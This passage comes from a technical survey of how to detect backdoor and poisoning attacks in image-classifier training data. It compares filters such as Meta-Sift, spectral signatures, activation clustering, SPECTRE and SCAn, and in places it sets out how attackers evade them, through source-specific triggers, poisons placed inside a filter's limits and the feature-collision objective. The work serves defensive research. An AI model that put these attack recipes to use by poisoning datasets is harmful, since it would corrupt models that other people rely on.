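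Some of the removal counts are also hard to reconcile. With 5,000 WaNet-warped poisons in CIFAR-10, LABOR removed 5,327 images. If it caught nearly all the poisons, it removed only a few hundred clean images, far fewer than in the test with 500 poisons. Yet the clustering step put about 17.5% of CIFAR-10 images in the wrong cluster, which should produce thousands of false alarms in both tests.

Luo and colleagues say that LABOR does not work against clean-label backdoors. A marked image of a bird belongs in the bird cluster and the classifier also labels it a bird, so there is no mismatch to detect. They suggest running a different filter alongside LABOR for such attacks.

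### Checks on the pixels

Some checks look at the picture itself and could, in principle, find a trigger on a correctly labelled image. One of the oldest ideas is to average all the images in a class, pixel by pixel, and measure how far each image is from that average:

d(x, y) = ‖x − μ_y‖₂

where μ_y is the average image for class y. This assumes that clean images of a class resemble their average more than poisons do. For natural photographs that is doubtful, because birds appear in different poses against different backgrounds, and their average is a blur.

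A small patch also has little effect on the distance. A 32-pixel colour image contains 3,072 colour values, and a 3-by-3 patch in one corner replaces 27 of them. If every value in a clean image differs from the class average by 60 levels, and the patch raises that difference to 128 for the values it replaces, the distance grows by about 1.5%. An increase that small is hard to distinguish from the ordinary variation between bird photographs.

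Zeng and colleagues used this distance to choose the most typical images in each class. With a dirty-label patch on a third of the class, 37 of the 100 chosen images were poisoned, slightly more than random selection would give. The distance worked much better on CIFAR-10 against a faint, smooth trigger spread over the whole picture and used in every class, where poisons were only 3% as common among the chosen images as in a random sample. That success did not carry over to German traffic signs, where the chosen images included 21% more of these poisons than a random sample would.

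Near-duplicate search compares images with each other instead of with an average. A program computes a short fingerprint for each image, designed to change little when someone resizes or slightly edits the file, and looks for pairs with similar fingerprints. A frog labelled "frog" and a nearly identical frog labelled "bird" would be worth checking. The search works only if the attacker edited a copy of a picture and the original is still available, either in the same collection or in a trusted public dataset. If the attacker replaced the original or started from private photographs, there is nothing to match. Web collections also contain many harmless copies, so a match alone is weak evidence of poisoning. Zeng and colleagues did not include this check in their comparison, so it has no error rates to compare with those of the other methods.

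The most successful pixel check in these tests looks at an image's frequencies. *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (2021) borrowed the idea from work on detecting computer-generated pictures. It uses the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradients to fine stripes. For one colour channel of an N-by-N image I, the strength of the pattern with horizontal frequency u and vertical frequency v is

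F(u, v) = c(u) c(v) Σₓ Σ_y I(x, y) cos[π(2x + 1)u / 2N] cos[π(2y + 1)v / 2N]

where c(u) and c(v) are scaling constants. Natural photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies, because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. A small patch with sharp edges adds energy at high frequencies, even when it is hard for a person to see.

A detector can learn to recognise this difference from a small number of trusted images. In one test by Zeng and colleagues, a frequency detector using 100 trusted images caught 89.27% of images with a simple patch and at least 99.80% of images with each of four other triggers, two of which earlier researchers had designed to be invisible. They report only the share of poisoned images caught, so it is unclear how many clean images a defender would lose. Photographs of gravel or dense foliage also have strong high frequencies, and so might files that have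 been sharpened or compressed in unusual ways.

An attacker can respond with a trigger that has few high frequencies. One example is the smooth trigger that Zeng and colleagues used against the class-average distance. They introduced it in the same work as the frequency detector and optimised it to stay at low frequencies.

### How a few poisons can spoil the trusted set

Loss ranking and the frequency detector both assume that every trusted image really is clean. Zeng and colleagues tested what happens when this is slightly wrong. They took five defences that need a trusted set and replaced a few of the trusted images with poisons. The table shows three of them:

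| Defence | What it does | Poisons in the trusted set | Result with a clean trusted set | Result with poisons in it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | Finds images with a trigger | 1 of 100 | Catches 99.95% of poisons | Catches 3.11% |
| I-BAU | Removes a backdoor from a trained model | 8 of 1,000 | Attack success rate 12.58% | Attack success rate 81.82% |
| MW-Net | Gives mislabelled images less weight in training | 20 of 100 | Accuracy 91.18% | Accuracy 81.84% |

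A single poisoned image made the frequency detector almost useless, presumably because the detector learned from it that the trigger is a normal part of clean photographs. MW-Net was much less fragile. With 20 of 100 labels wrong, its accuracy was still well above the 69.99% of an undefended model.

Defences of the same type can also differ in how many poisons they tolerate. With Neural Cleanse, another method for removing backdoors, it took 30 poisons in 1,000 for the attack success rate to rise from 18.83% to 62.67%. Both Neural Cleanse and I-BAU put an artificial trigger on some of the trusted images and retrain the model to ignore it. I-BAU does this to fewer images, so real poisons can outweigh them more easily, according to Zeng and colleagues.

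The exact figure of 3.11% should not carry too much weight. In a later experiment, Zeng and colleagues drew the 100 trusted images at random from a collection in which 5% of the images were poisoned, so about five of them were probably poisoned. The detector still caught 44.88% of images with the same type of patch, which is poor but much better than 3.11% with a single poison. The damage seems to depend heavily on which images get into the trusted set and on the experimental set-up.

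Careful review makes a poisoned trusted set less likely but does not rule it out. Suppose 5% of a collection carries a dirty-label backdoor and reviewers perform like the professional labellers described earlier, who missed 10.8% of such poisons and flagged 9.13% of clean images. About 0.6% of the images they pass will be poisoned, and a trusted set of 100 of these images has a 46% chance of containing at least one poison. The chance is much higher for clean-label poisons, because the labellers missed most of them.

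Some defenders cannot get clean images from elsewhere either. *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (2024) gives the example of crowdsourced video, where someone would have to monitor both the filming and the uploading to be sure the data is clean. It adds that companies that buy models may be unwilling to collect clean data for them.

### Selecting a trusted set with Meta-Sift

Zeng and colleagues designed Meta-Sift to pick out about 1,000 images, all of them clean, when the defender has only the suspect collection. This is easier than finding every poisoned image because Meta-Sift can leave out thousands of other clean images.

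The idea is to split the collection so that a model trained on one part does as badly as possible on the other. A model trained only on clean images should do badly on poisons, because it has never learned that a corner patch means "bird" or that some frogs carry the wrong label. Write D for the collection, B for the part used in training, and zᵢ for an image with its label. The best split is then

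B* = argmax over B of Σ L(θ*(B), zᵢ), summed over the images outside B

where θ*(B) = argmin over θ of Σ L(θ, zⱼ), summed over the images inside B

The second line trains a model on B, and the first chooses B to maximize that model's loss on the remaining images. B must contain the same number of images from each class and at least a share 1 − ε of the collection, where ε is the largest poison rate the defender considers possible. The size condition matters because a model trained only on poisons would also do badly on clean images. If most images are clean, requiring B to be the larger part favours a clean B.

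Finding the exact answer would mean training a new model for every possible split, which is hopeless for 50,000 images. Meta-Sift therefore replaces the choice between "in" and "out" with a weight vᵢ between 0 and 1, and looks for weights that maximise

Σ (1 − vᵢ) L(θ*(v), zᵢ), where θ*(v) = argmin over θ of Σ vᵢ L(θ, zᵢ)

An image with a weight near 1 counts mostly towards training, and one with a weight near 0 counts mostly towards the test. A small network sets each weight from the image's current loss, so the program doesn't have to adjust 50,000 weights separately. The whole procedure is as follows:

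1. Train a classifier on the full collection for one pass, with every weight equal to 1.
2. Go through the collection once more in small batches. For each batch, make a trial update to the classifier, use the result to improve the weighting network, then update the classifier properly with the new weights.
3. Repeat the first two steps from different random starting points. Zeng and colleagues mostly used five runs.
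4. Randomly crop, rotate, flip and blur the images, and let each trained pair of networks give every image a weight.
5. Average the weights for each image and keep the images with the highest averages in each class.

This method resembles the loss ranking at the start of the section, because an image's weight depends only on its loss. The main differences are that the classifier trains on the suspect collection itself, and only briefly, and that images it fits poorly lose influence during training.

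Averaging over several runs and randomly changing the images both greatly increase the number of clean images that can be selected before a poisoned one gets in. With a dirty-label backdoor in 5% of CIFAR-10, that number was 1,550 for a single run, 5,170 for five runs and 5,330 for ten. Without the random changes, it was 280.

### How Meta-Sift compares with other automatic methods

Zeng and colleagues compared Meta-Sift with five ways of scoring outliers, each of which chose the 100 least suspicious images per class. The table shows how many of the 100 images chosen from the attacked class were clean:

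| Selection method | Flipped labels | Narcissus (clean-label backdoor) | Feature collisions | Dirty-label backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 83.3 | 90 | 90 | 66.7 |
| Distance to the class average | 92 | 90 | 90 | 63 |
| Distance to a reconstructed typical image | 93.3 | 0 | 72.7 | 62 |
| Spectral score, based on learned features | 82.7 | 94 | 87 | 76 |
| Loss early in training | 69 | 82 | 92.4 | 67 |
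| Self-influence, an image's effect on the training loss | 72 | 88.3 | 91.7 | 70.3 |
| Meta-Sift | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

In a larger test with 12 attacks on CIFAR-10, the five older methods did worse than random selection in 25 of 60 cases, and only one of the 60 selections was completely clean. Meta-Sift's selection was clean for all 12 attacks. It also had perfect scores on traffic signs, celebrity faces and three ten-class subsets of ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 it took about 500 seconds, while the methods that needed a fully trained model took over 5,400.

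The early-loss method did badly because poisoned images can have either low or high losses. It treats images with a low loss as suspicious, since a classifier trained on the suspect collection learns many triggers quickly. Flipped labels are hard to learn, so they have a high loss and the method ranked them as the cleanest images. When 20% of all labels were wrong, about 90% of the images it selected as clean were mislabelled. Loss ranking with a trusted classifier instead treats high losses as suspicious. A defender who doesn't know the attack should therefore check the images with the lowest losses and those with the highest.

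This comparison is a little unfair to the older methods, because most of them were designed to remove the strangest images, not to pick the most ordinary ones. A method could rank half the poisons as the most suspicious images, which would be useful to a reviewer, and still rank several others among the least suspicious. The published results also contain at least one mistake. For one attack with a 20% poison rate, Zeng and colleagues report that the early-loss method chose 7.3 times as many poisons as random selection, but the maximum possible is five times as many, when every selected image is a poison.

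### Limits of the perfect score

Meta-Sift's 100% precision applies to small selections. Zeng and colleagues conclude that it can reliably select about 5% of a collection, which is enough for most defences that need a trusted set but far too little to train a good model on. The method also needs most of the images to be clean. Its selection was still clean when 40% of the images were poisoned, but at 50%, between 12% and 32% of the selected images were poisons, depending on the attack. They also tested some clean-label attacks with 1% of the class poisoned, but this was an easier test, since more than a third of random 100-image samples from such a class would contain no poison.

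Zeng and colleagues tried to defeat their own method, Meta-Sift, by adding noise to the poisons. In one test, the noise gave the poisons a very low loss under a model trained on clean data. In the other, it gave them high weights from networks that Meta-Sift had already trained. The selection stayed clean both times, because the defender trains new networks on the altered collection. But the noise also cut the success rate of the Narcissus backdoor from 100% to below 10%, so those tests don't show that Meta-Sift can withstand a version of Narcissus that still works. The dirty-label backdoor is better evidence, because its success rate was still about 90%. Zeng and colleagues leave open whether someone could design a practical attack that evades Meta-Sift.

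Meta-Sift also does not return a list of poisons. *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* points out that using it to identify them requires knowing the poison rate or guessing a threshold. An image outside the selected 1,000 may be poisoned, or it may be clean but have a lower weight. The selected images are useful as input to another check. The frequency detector caught 88.54% of patched images with them as its trusted set, almost the same as the 89.27% it caught with images known to be clean.

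The CLIP scores can also be used to build a much larger trusted set. Xu and colleagues used them to class about 70% of a collection as clean, then gave these images to defences that normally use a separate clean set of 5%. Against simple dirty-label backdoors, one repair method cut the attack success rate to 1.4% with the CLIP selection, compared with 51.1% with the separate clean set. I-BAU did worse with the CLIP selection, leaving a success rate of 25.7% instead of 16.5%. Perhaps a few poisons remained in the selection, since I-BAU tolerates so few. However, it did better with the same type of selection against more elaborate triggers.

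*Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) later compared Meta-Sift with a new method for selecting clean images when developers start from a network that somebody else has already trained. The new method selected only clean images in 212 of 225 combinations of dataset, attack and poison rate, and included at least one poison in the other 13. Because a method built for this setting still failed about 6% of the time, a defender should not assume that Meta-Sift's perfect score will carry over to new attacks and new types of training. Here too, the defender can check directly by seeding a copy of the collection with known poisons, running the selection, and counting how many are selected.

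## Filtering on learned features

A trigger that recolours a single pixel has little effect on pixel checks. It has a much larger effect on a network trained on the poisoned collection, because the trigger reliably predicts the label "bird". Feature filters exploit this difference. The defender trains a network on the suspect collection, accepting that it may learn a backdoor, and then looks for images with unusual feature vectors.

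### Why training makes a trigger easier to find

Training strengthens whatever helps the network predict labels. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, argue that the network's features should therefore amplify a trigger until the poisoned images can be distinguished from clean ones. They compared 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 images with 500 poisoned ones that had the same label. Scores computed from the pixels overlapped, while the same scores computed from a late layer clearly separated the two groups. The pixel scores failed to separate them even when Tran and colleagues stopped flipping and shifting the images during training, so that the trigger stayed in the same place.

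In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) made a similar comparison on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They divided the images with each label into two groups and checked how well these matched the clean and poisoned images. When 10% of the images were poisoned, grouping by features classified 99.97% of all the images correctly. Grouping by pixels classified only 58.6% correctly, which is worse than calling every image clean.

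Chen and colleagues suggest another reason why the groups separate. A marked frog labelled "bird" still looks like a frog, and the network must still tell ordinary frogs from ordinary birds. The marked frog's feature vector therefore contains traces of both the frog and the trigger. Training doesn't require the network to separate kinds of birds, so clean birds should differ less among themselves. This argument applies only to dirty-label poisons, because when the marked image is a real bird, any separation has to come from the trigger and other alterations.

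### Scoring images along one direction

Tran and colleagues' filter, called spectral signatures, looks for the direction in feature space along which a class varies most:

1. Train a network on the whole suspect collection.
2. Take all the images with one label, such as "bird", and record the feature vector hᵢ of each.
3. Subtract the average vector h̄ of the class from every hᵢ.
4. Put the results into a matrix, one row per image, and compute its top singular vector v. This is the direction of greatest variation.
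5. Score each image by its squared projection onto that direction:

   τᵢ = ((hᵢ − h̄) · v)²

6. Remove the highest-scoring images, 1.5 times as many as the assumed number of poisons.
7. Do the same for every other label, then train a new network from scratch on the remaining images.

The top singular value measures how much the class varies along v, since its square is the sum of all the scores. It was 1,194 for clean birds and rose to 1,613 when Tran and colleagues added aeroplanes with a trigger and the label "bird". The second singular value rose only from 1,116 to 1,207. When they added poisoned cars to the cat class, the top value rose from 1,017 to 1,884. In both classes, the poisoned images had created a new main direction of variation.

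Poisons get high scores only if they are a small part of the class. If a fraction ε of the class is poisoned, the class average lies ε of the way from the centre of the clean images to the centre of the poisons. At 10%, the poisons' centre is nine times as far from the average as the clean centre is, so its score is 81 times as high. At 40%, its score is only 2.25 times as high, and above 50% the clean images would tend to score higher.

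Tran and colleagues tested 18 backdoors with 250 poisons each, using single pixels and small shapes as triggers. One round of filtering removed at least 249 of the 250 poisons whenever the attack had succeeded at least 97% of the time. Filtering did worst on the weakest attack, which had succeeded 74.2% of the time. It left 57 poisons, perhaps because the network had not learned that trigger well enough to amplify it. Those 57 were too few to keep the backdoor working. After retraining, the attack succeeded 2.0% of the time, compared with 1.2% for a network trained on clean data. The success rates of all 18 attacks fell to within 1.5 percentage points of the rate for a clean network.

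The filter also worked when Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a more varied class called "pets". It removed every poisoned car image with that label.

The procedure removes many clean images. As published, it removes the same number of images from every class, because the defender doesn't know which class the attacker chose. If the defender assumes 250 poisons, the procedure removes 375 images from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in total, and at least 3,500 of these are clean. It would remove as many from a collection with no poison. Average accuracy stayed at about 92% to 93% in the tests but, as with LABOR, the average may not reflect losses on unusual images.

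### How far apart the two groups must be

Tran and colleagues also prove a condition under which the filter works. Suppose that a share ε of the class is poisoned, that μ_c and μ_p are the average feature vectors of the clean and poisoned images, and that neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction. It is then enough that

‖μ_c − μ_p‖² ≥ 6σ² / ε

If this holds, some threshold on the score has fewer than a share ε of the clean images above it and fewer than a share ε of the poisons below it. This version treats the averages and variances as known exactly. For a finite sample, their version replaces the 6 with a 10 and requires enough images for the number of feature dimensions. Taking square roots gives the distance between the two averages:

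| Poisoned share of the class | Distance that suffices | Distance that suffices in a finite sample |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.7σ | 10σ |
| 5% | 11σ | 14.1σ |
| 1% | 24.5σ | 31.6σ |

The distance required between the clean and poisoned averages grows as poisons become rarer, because a few images have little effect on the variance of the whole class. If the averages are a distance d apart and a fraction ε of the images is poisoned, the separation adds ε(1 − ε)d² to the variance along the line joining them. That is 0.09d² at a poison rate of 10%, but only about 0.01d² at 1%. The filter needs this extra variance to be large enough to turn v towards the poisons.

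The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so poisons that are closer than this may still be easy to find. The proof covers features with almost any distribution. If the clean and poisoned images instead both followed a bell curve with the same spread in every direction, and 10% of the class were poisoned, a distance of 5σ would be plenty. A suitable threshold would then miss about 1% of the poisons and flag about 5% of the clean images.

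The published figures for birds and aeroplanes allow a rough check of this condition. Adding the poisons moved the average feature vector by 6.2. If there were 500 poisons among 5,500 images, as in the stronger of Tran and colleagues' two settings, the averages for clean and poisoned images were about 68 apart. The clean birds had a standard deviation of about 17 in their most variable direction, so the distance was at most about 4σ, while the condition requires 8.1σ at that poison rate. The filter still removed all but 7 of the 500 poisons in what appears to be the same attack.

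A defender cannot check the condition in advance either, because calculating the two averages requires knowing which images are poisoned. The condition is more useful for explaining why this filter is less effective at low poison rates.

### Splitting each class into two clusters

Chen and colleagues' activation clustering divides each class into two groups instead of scoring images one by one. The defender again trains a network on the suspect collection and records the output of its last hidden layer for each image. Independent component analysis reduces each output vector to ten numbers. The k-means algorithm then forms the two groups so that images are close to the centre of their own group.

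K-means always returns two clusters, even for a clean class, so the defender has to decide whether one of them is poisoned. Chen and colleagues tried three tests:

- **Relative size.** Clean classes tend to split into roughly equal halves, while a poisoned class has a small cluster of poisons. The defender distrusts any cluster smaller than the largest plausible poison rate.
- **Silhouette score.** This measures how much closer images are to their own cluster than to the other one. A high score suggests that the class really does contain two groups.
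- **Retraining without the cluster.** The defender trains a new network on everything else and uses it to classify the images in the cluster. If it calls most of the "birds" frogs, the cluster is probably poisoned.

The size test and the silhouette score take little compute but can be unreliable. One clean class of digits split 30/70, while a class of traffic signs with 30% poison split 29/71. The traffic-sign class also had the same silhouette score, 0.09, with and without the poison. Retraining worked in every case. For each cluster, Chen and colleagues divided the number of images that the new network gave their original label by the number it gave the most common other label. The ratio was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.54 for clean ones. But retraining requires another network for each suspicious cluster, and it would probably miss a clean-label backdoor, because a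 new network should still recognise most of the marked birds as birds.

Chen and colleagues also suggest showing a reviewer the average image of each cluster and a mosaic of its members. In one mosaic from a class labelled as speed limits, every picture is a stop sign with a yellow note on it. These images are hard to miss when grouped together, even for a reviewer who might overlook one in a queue of thousands.

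The clustering itself was almost perfect in their tests, including when they merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and added poisons from three other digits. But at least 10% of the class was poisoned in every test. With fewer poisons, k-means may instead split the clean images along some natural difference, such as light and dark backgrounds. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) also notes that clean and poisoned features do not separate well when the trigger is very subtle, such as a single pixel on CIFAR-10.

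### Rescaling the features before scoring

Spectral signatures can fail when clean images vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the poison. Suppose the feature vectors of clean birds have a standard deviation of 20 in a direction that reflects the background and 2 in another direction. If 5% of the class is poisoned and the poisons are shifted by 20 in the narrower direction, they lie ten standard deviations from the clean birds. But they raise the variance in that direction only from 4 to 23, compared with 400 in the background direction, so the filter would score the birds by their backgrounds.

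*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by whitening the features, which means rescaling them so that clean images vary equally in every direction. In the example, the clean variance becomes 1 in both directions, and the poisons raise the variance in the originally narrow direction to 5.75, making that direction stand out.

The difficulty is that whitening requires the covariance of the clean images, a table of how much each feature varies and how the features vary together, and the defender has only the mixture. Whitening with the covariance of the mixture would be self-defeating, because it makes the whole class vary equally in every direction, poisons included. Hayase and colleagues therefore use a robust estimator, a method whose result a small share of unusual images cannot change much. SPECTRE works as follows:

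1. Reduce the feature vectors, which have 4,096 entries in their experiments, to k dimensions. A robust estimate in 4,096 dimensions would need far more than the 5,000 images in a class.
2. Estimate the clean mean μ̂ and covariance Σ̂ robustly.
3. Whiten each reduced vector: zᵢ = Σ̂^(−1/2)(hᵢ − μ̂).
4. Compute the score

   τᵢ = zᵢᵀ Q zᵢ / Tr(Q), where Q = exp(α(S − I) / (‖S‖ − 1))

S is the covariance of the whitened vectors, I is the identity matrix, ‖S‖ is the largest variance in any direction, and Tr(Q) is the sum of the diagonal entries of Q. In the fifth step, the defender removes 1.5 times as many images as the assumed number of poisons and retrains the model.

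The number α controls how much weight the score gives to the directions in which the features vary most. With α = 0, every direction counts equally and the score is the squared distance from the centre, divided by k. As α grows, the score approaches the squared projection that spectral signatures use. Hayase and colleagues set α to 4, because a weak backdoor tends to show in a single direction while a strong one can show in several.

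No fixed k worked for all the attacks, so the program tries many values and keeps the one that gives the highest average score. It uses the same average to predict which class the attacker targeted, and was right for every attack with a success rate above 33%. However, it would also select a class if the dataset were clean.

Hayase and colleagues compared the three filters on CIFAR-10, with marked lorries labelled "deer". In some tests they divided the poisons into groups, each with a different trigger, and put all the triggers together on the test images. This spreads the trace over several directions. The table shows the attack success rate after filtering and retraining:

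| Trigger | Poisons | No filter | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| One pixel | 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 0.1% |
| One pixel | 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 84.2% | 0.0% |
| Three pixels, one per group | 500 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 96.3% | 0.0% |
| Faint stripes | 500 | 97.5% | 97.6% | 98.7% | 0.4% |

With 125 one-pixel poisons, the two older filters seem to have made the attack stronger. Ordinary variation between training runs may explain much of the difference. Hayase and colleagues attribute the spectral signatures result to the filter removing clean images instead of poisons, but it removed fewer than 200 images from a class of more than 5,000, so it could hardly have changed the proportion of poisons.

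The result for 250 one-pixel poisons is harder to reconcile with that of Tran and colleagues, whose filter left at most 14 of 250 poisons in the data for attacks with similar success rates. The two groups used nearly the same network but different triggers and pairs of classes.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to clustering. Hayase and colleagues helped the filter by specifying which cluster to clean, but then removed images from that cluster at random. If the cluster held 2,000 images, including all the poisoned ones, most of the poisoned images would have remained.

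SPECTRE also found every poison in all nine tests on the clean-label backdoors of Turner and colleagues, including tests with only 62 poisons. Spectral signatures found all 250 poisons in two of the tests, but when Hayase and colleagues halved the number of poisons in those attacks, the method found one of 125 in one attack and none in the other.

Further tests confirm that the robust estimate improves detection. With 250 poisons divided among three pixel triggers, the score detected none without whitening, 119 with ordinary whitening and 245 with robust whitening.

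SPECTRE still needs an assumed poison rate, both for the robust estimate and to decide how many images to remove. It removes 1.5 times the assumed number of poisoned images, so at least a third of the removed images are clean if the assumption is right. SPECTRE's designers produced all these results on one dataset, against attackers who did not adapt to it.

SPECTRE did less well in an outside test reported in *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023), which applied it to distilled datasets. A distilled dataset is a few synthetic images into which a program has compressed a large collection. SPECTRE separated clean and poisoned images in one test on SVHN, the set of house numbers, but not in one on CIFAR-10. On STL10, another set of photographs, its detection accuracy was never above 50%. Distilled images are fewer than ordinary photographs and very different from them, so these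 failures may not carry over to an ordinary collection.

Dividing the poisons among three triggers defeated spectral signatures, and an attacker can even give every image its own trigger. Abbasi and colleagues consider spectral and activation filters effective against many dirty-label and patch attacks, but say that many classical data-cleaning tools work poorly against triggers that vary between images.

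### Comparing each class with the others

An ordinary trigger can dominate an image's features almost completely. *Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which the researchers pasted a trigger onto random images from outside the network's classes, and the backdoored network assigned at least 98.7% of them to the target class. This dominance helps filters separate poisoned images from clean ones, but an attacker can reduce it.

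An attacker can make poisoned images harder to separate by their features if the backdoor works for only one source class. The attacker adds frogs marked with the trigger and labelled "bird", along with some marked aeroplanes and lorries that keep their correct labels. The network then has to learn that the trigger means "bird" only on a frog, so the features of a marked frog depend on much more than the trigger. When Tang and colleagues tested this on German traffic signs and plotted the target class along its two main directions of variation, the clean and poisoned images overlapped. The attack still succeeded at least 96% of the time, with 2% of the collection carrying the trigger and a wrong label, and up to 1% carrying the trigger and a correct label.

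Their filter, SCAn, compares classes with each other. It assumes that each feature vector is the sum of a part that identifies the class and a part that describes variation within it, such as lighting or pose:

r = μ_t + e

Here μ_t is the same for all images of class t, and e follows the same distribution in every class. A poisoned class breaks this pattern because it has two centres, one for real birds and one for marked frogs. SCAn tests for this in four steps:

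1. Estimate the covariance S of the variation e from a trusted set.
2. For each class in the suspect collection, fit one centre μ and then two centres μ₁ and μ₂, assigning each image to one of the two.
3. Measure how much better two centres fit:

   J = Σ [(r − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (r − μ) − (r − μⱼ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (r − μⱼ)]

   where μⱼ is the centre assigned to the image.
4. Flag a class if its J is far from the median J of all the classes, relative to how much J usually varies between classes.

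Step 4 is necessary because two centres generally fit better than one, even in a clean class. An unusually large improvement indicates a poisoned class.

Tang and colleagues tested SCAn and activation clustering on 1,376 backdoored traffic-sign networks and 320 backdoored CIFAR-10 networks for each type of backdoor. The table shows the share of clean classes that each filter flagged when its threshold was set to catch 95% of the poisoned classes:

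| Filter | Traffic signs, ordinary backdoor | Traffic signs, one source class | CIFAR-10, ordinary backdoor | CIFAR-10, one source class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 0% | 77.5% | 0% | 21.1% |
| SCAn | 0% | 0.15% | 0% | 0% |

With 43 types of traffic sign, a false positive rate of 77.5% means wrongly flagging about 33 of the 42 clean classes. These rates are for classes, so they are not directly comparable with the image-level rates of other filters. Tang and colleagues say that spectral signatures also fail against this attack, but they published no results to show this.

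SCAn needs a trusted set, though not a large or perfect one. In one test, clean images amounting to 0.3% of the collection were enough. SCAn also kept working when up to 17% of the trusted images in each class were poisoned, whereas a single poison could ruin the frequency detector described earlier. SCAn uses the trusted images only to estimate how much images vary within a class, and a few poisons do not change that estimate much.

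SCAn has more trouble when an attacker targets many classes at once, because comparing a class with the median works only if most classes are clean. With a trusted set of 1% of the collection, it began to miss poisoned classes when eight or more triggers each targeted a different class. With a trusted set of 18%, it could handle attacks on 21 of the 43 traffic-sign classes. When Tang and colleagues targeted more than half the classes of ImageNet, the network's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 71.1% and the attack success rate from 99.3% to 58.4%, so such an attack is weaker and easier to notice.

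They also tried to defeat SCAn by repeatedly adjusting the trigger, retraining the network and checking whether J fell. J had not fallen meaningfully after 10,000 rounds, which took a month on two graphics processors. This attacker could only try triggers and observe the result, but one with more knowledge might do better. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* reports that SCAn could not reliably identify the target class of its attack.

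SCAn assumes that all classes vary in the same way. This is plausible for faces and traffic signs, where lighting and angle affect every class similarly, but more doubtful for a collection in which one class is "stop sign" and another is "animal". A defender can check the assumption by running SCAn on trusted images alone and seeing whether it flags any classes.

The source-specific attack gives each marked frog image a wrong label, so reviewers or a classifier trained on trusted images can still find many of the mislabeled images even if every feature filter fails.

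### Distance from the class centre

A simpler filter applies the class-average check described earlier to feature vectors instead of pixels. It removes the images whose vectors are furthest from the average for their class, the centroid. The filter gives every direction equal weight, so the natural differences between birds can hide a shift in one direction. Tran and colleagues tried a similar measure, the length of each feature vector, and found that the lengths for clean and poisoned images overlapped substantially.

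Robust whitening helps here too. With α = 0, SPECTRE ranks images by their whitened distance from the centre. Hayase and colleagues used this ranking to remove 1.5 times as many images as there were poisons. This left 3 of 500 poisons with one pixel trigger, 69 of 250 with two and 22 of 62 with three. The usual setting, α = 4, left 0, 30 and 5 respectively.

### Poisons placed inside the filter's limits

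All these filters are easier to pass if the attacker plans for them. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) studied such an attacker, who aimed to raise a classifier's overall error, not to plant a backdoor. They tested five filters, each of which removed the 5% of every class that scored highest on one measure: distance from the centroid, distance along the line between the two classes' centroids, training loss, distance from the main directions of variation, or distance from the nearest neighbours.

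Koh and colleagues treat the attack as an optimisation problem in which the attacker looks for poisons that make the trained classifier as inaccurate as possible while staying within the filter's limits. With the centroid filter, every poison must lie within the cut-off distance of its class centroid. The attacker can predict the cut-off well, because a few poisons hardly move the centroid. If poisons make up 3% of a class and all lie at distance r from the clean centroid in the same direction, the centroid moves by only 0.03r.

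Filters based on neighbours, loss or the main directions of variation respond more to small groups, so an attacker can exploit them by putting many poisons in almost the same place. The poisons then have each other as close neighbours. The classifier is also more likely to fit the whole group, which lowers the poisons' loss, and the main directions may shift towards the group. Concentrating the poisons need not weaken the attack. Koh and colleagues prove that, for two common types of linear classifier with two classes, and as long as the filter's limits are convex and fixed, an attacker can achieve any result possible with many different poisons by using copies of just two, one per class. Removing exact duplicates would not help much, since the attacker can add a little noise to each copy.

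With 3% poisoned data, the attacks raised a spam filter's error from 3% to 24% and a film review classifier's error from 12% to 29%, whichever of the five data filters the defender used. Older attacks that did not account for the data filters were ineffective against them.

The results on images were much weaker. Koh and colleagues tested one of their three attacks on two image tasks. Adding 3% poison raised the error from about 1% to 8% on photographs of dogs and fish, but hardly changed it on handwritten 1s and 7s. They suggest that the number of features and the distance between the classes may explain why results vary so much between datasets.

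The attacker in these tests also had several advantages. They knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. The classifiers were linear and had only two classes. Unlike a deep network, they did not learn new features from the poisoned data. For the dogs and fish, the classifier used 2,048 features from an existing network, and Koh and colleagues let the attacker set them to any values. A real attacker has to find a picture that produces the desired features and still looks like a dog or a fish.

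The centroid filter was still worth using because it limits how much damage each poison can do. Without it, an attacker could place a poison arbitrarily far from the centroid and change the classifier as much as they liked. However, an image that passes the filter is not necessarily clean. Later attackers applied the same reasoning to backdoors by designing poisons that do not form a separate group in feature space.

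## Feature collision poisons and the nearest-neighbour check

The feature collision attack by Shafahi and colleagues places each poison among images with a different label in feature space. Reviewers cannot see this, but a simple check on each image's nearest neighbours can find the poison.

### The attacker's objective

Suppose the attacker wants a particular aeroplane photograph t, the target, to be classified as a frog. They start from an ordinary frog photograph b, the base image. If f(x) is the feature vector that the network computes for an image x, the poison is

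p = argmin over x of ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

The term ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² is small when the image x has nearly the same feature vector as the aeroplane, and ‖x − b‖² is small when its pixels are nearly those of the frog. β sets the balance between the two terms. If β is very large, the best solution is the unaltered frog, which does no harm. If β is zero, a copy of the aeroplane is a perfect solution, but a person would see that it isn't a frog. With a suitable β, the solution looks like a frog to a person but has the features of an aeroplane.

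The poison is therefore close to clean frogs in pixels but far from them in feature space. Shafahi et al. note that a clean copy of the network would classify it as an aeroplane. Ranking images by their loss under that network should then put the poison near the top of the list, and for this attack the ranking may be more reliable than a human reviewer.

### How a tiny pixel change can move the features so far

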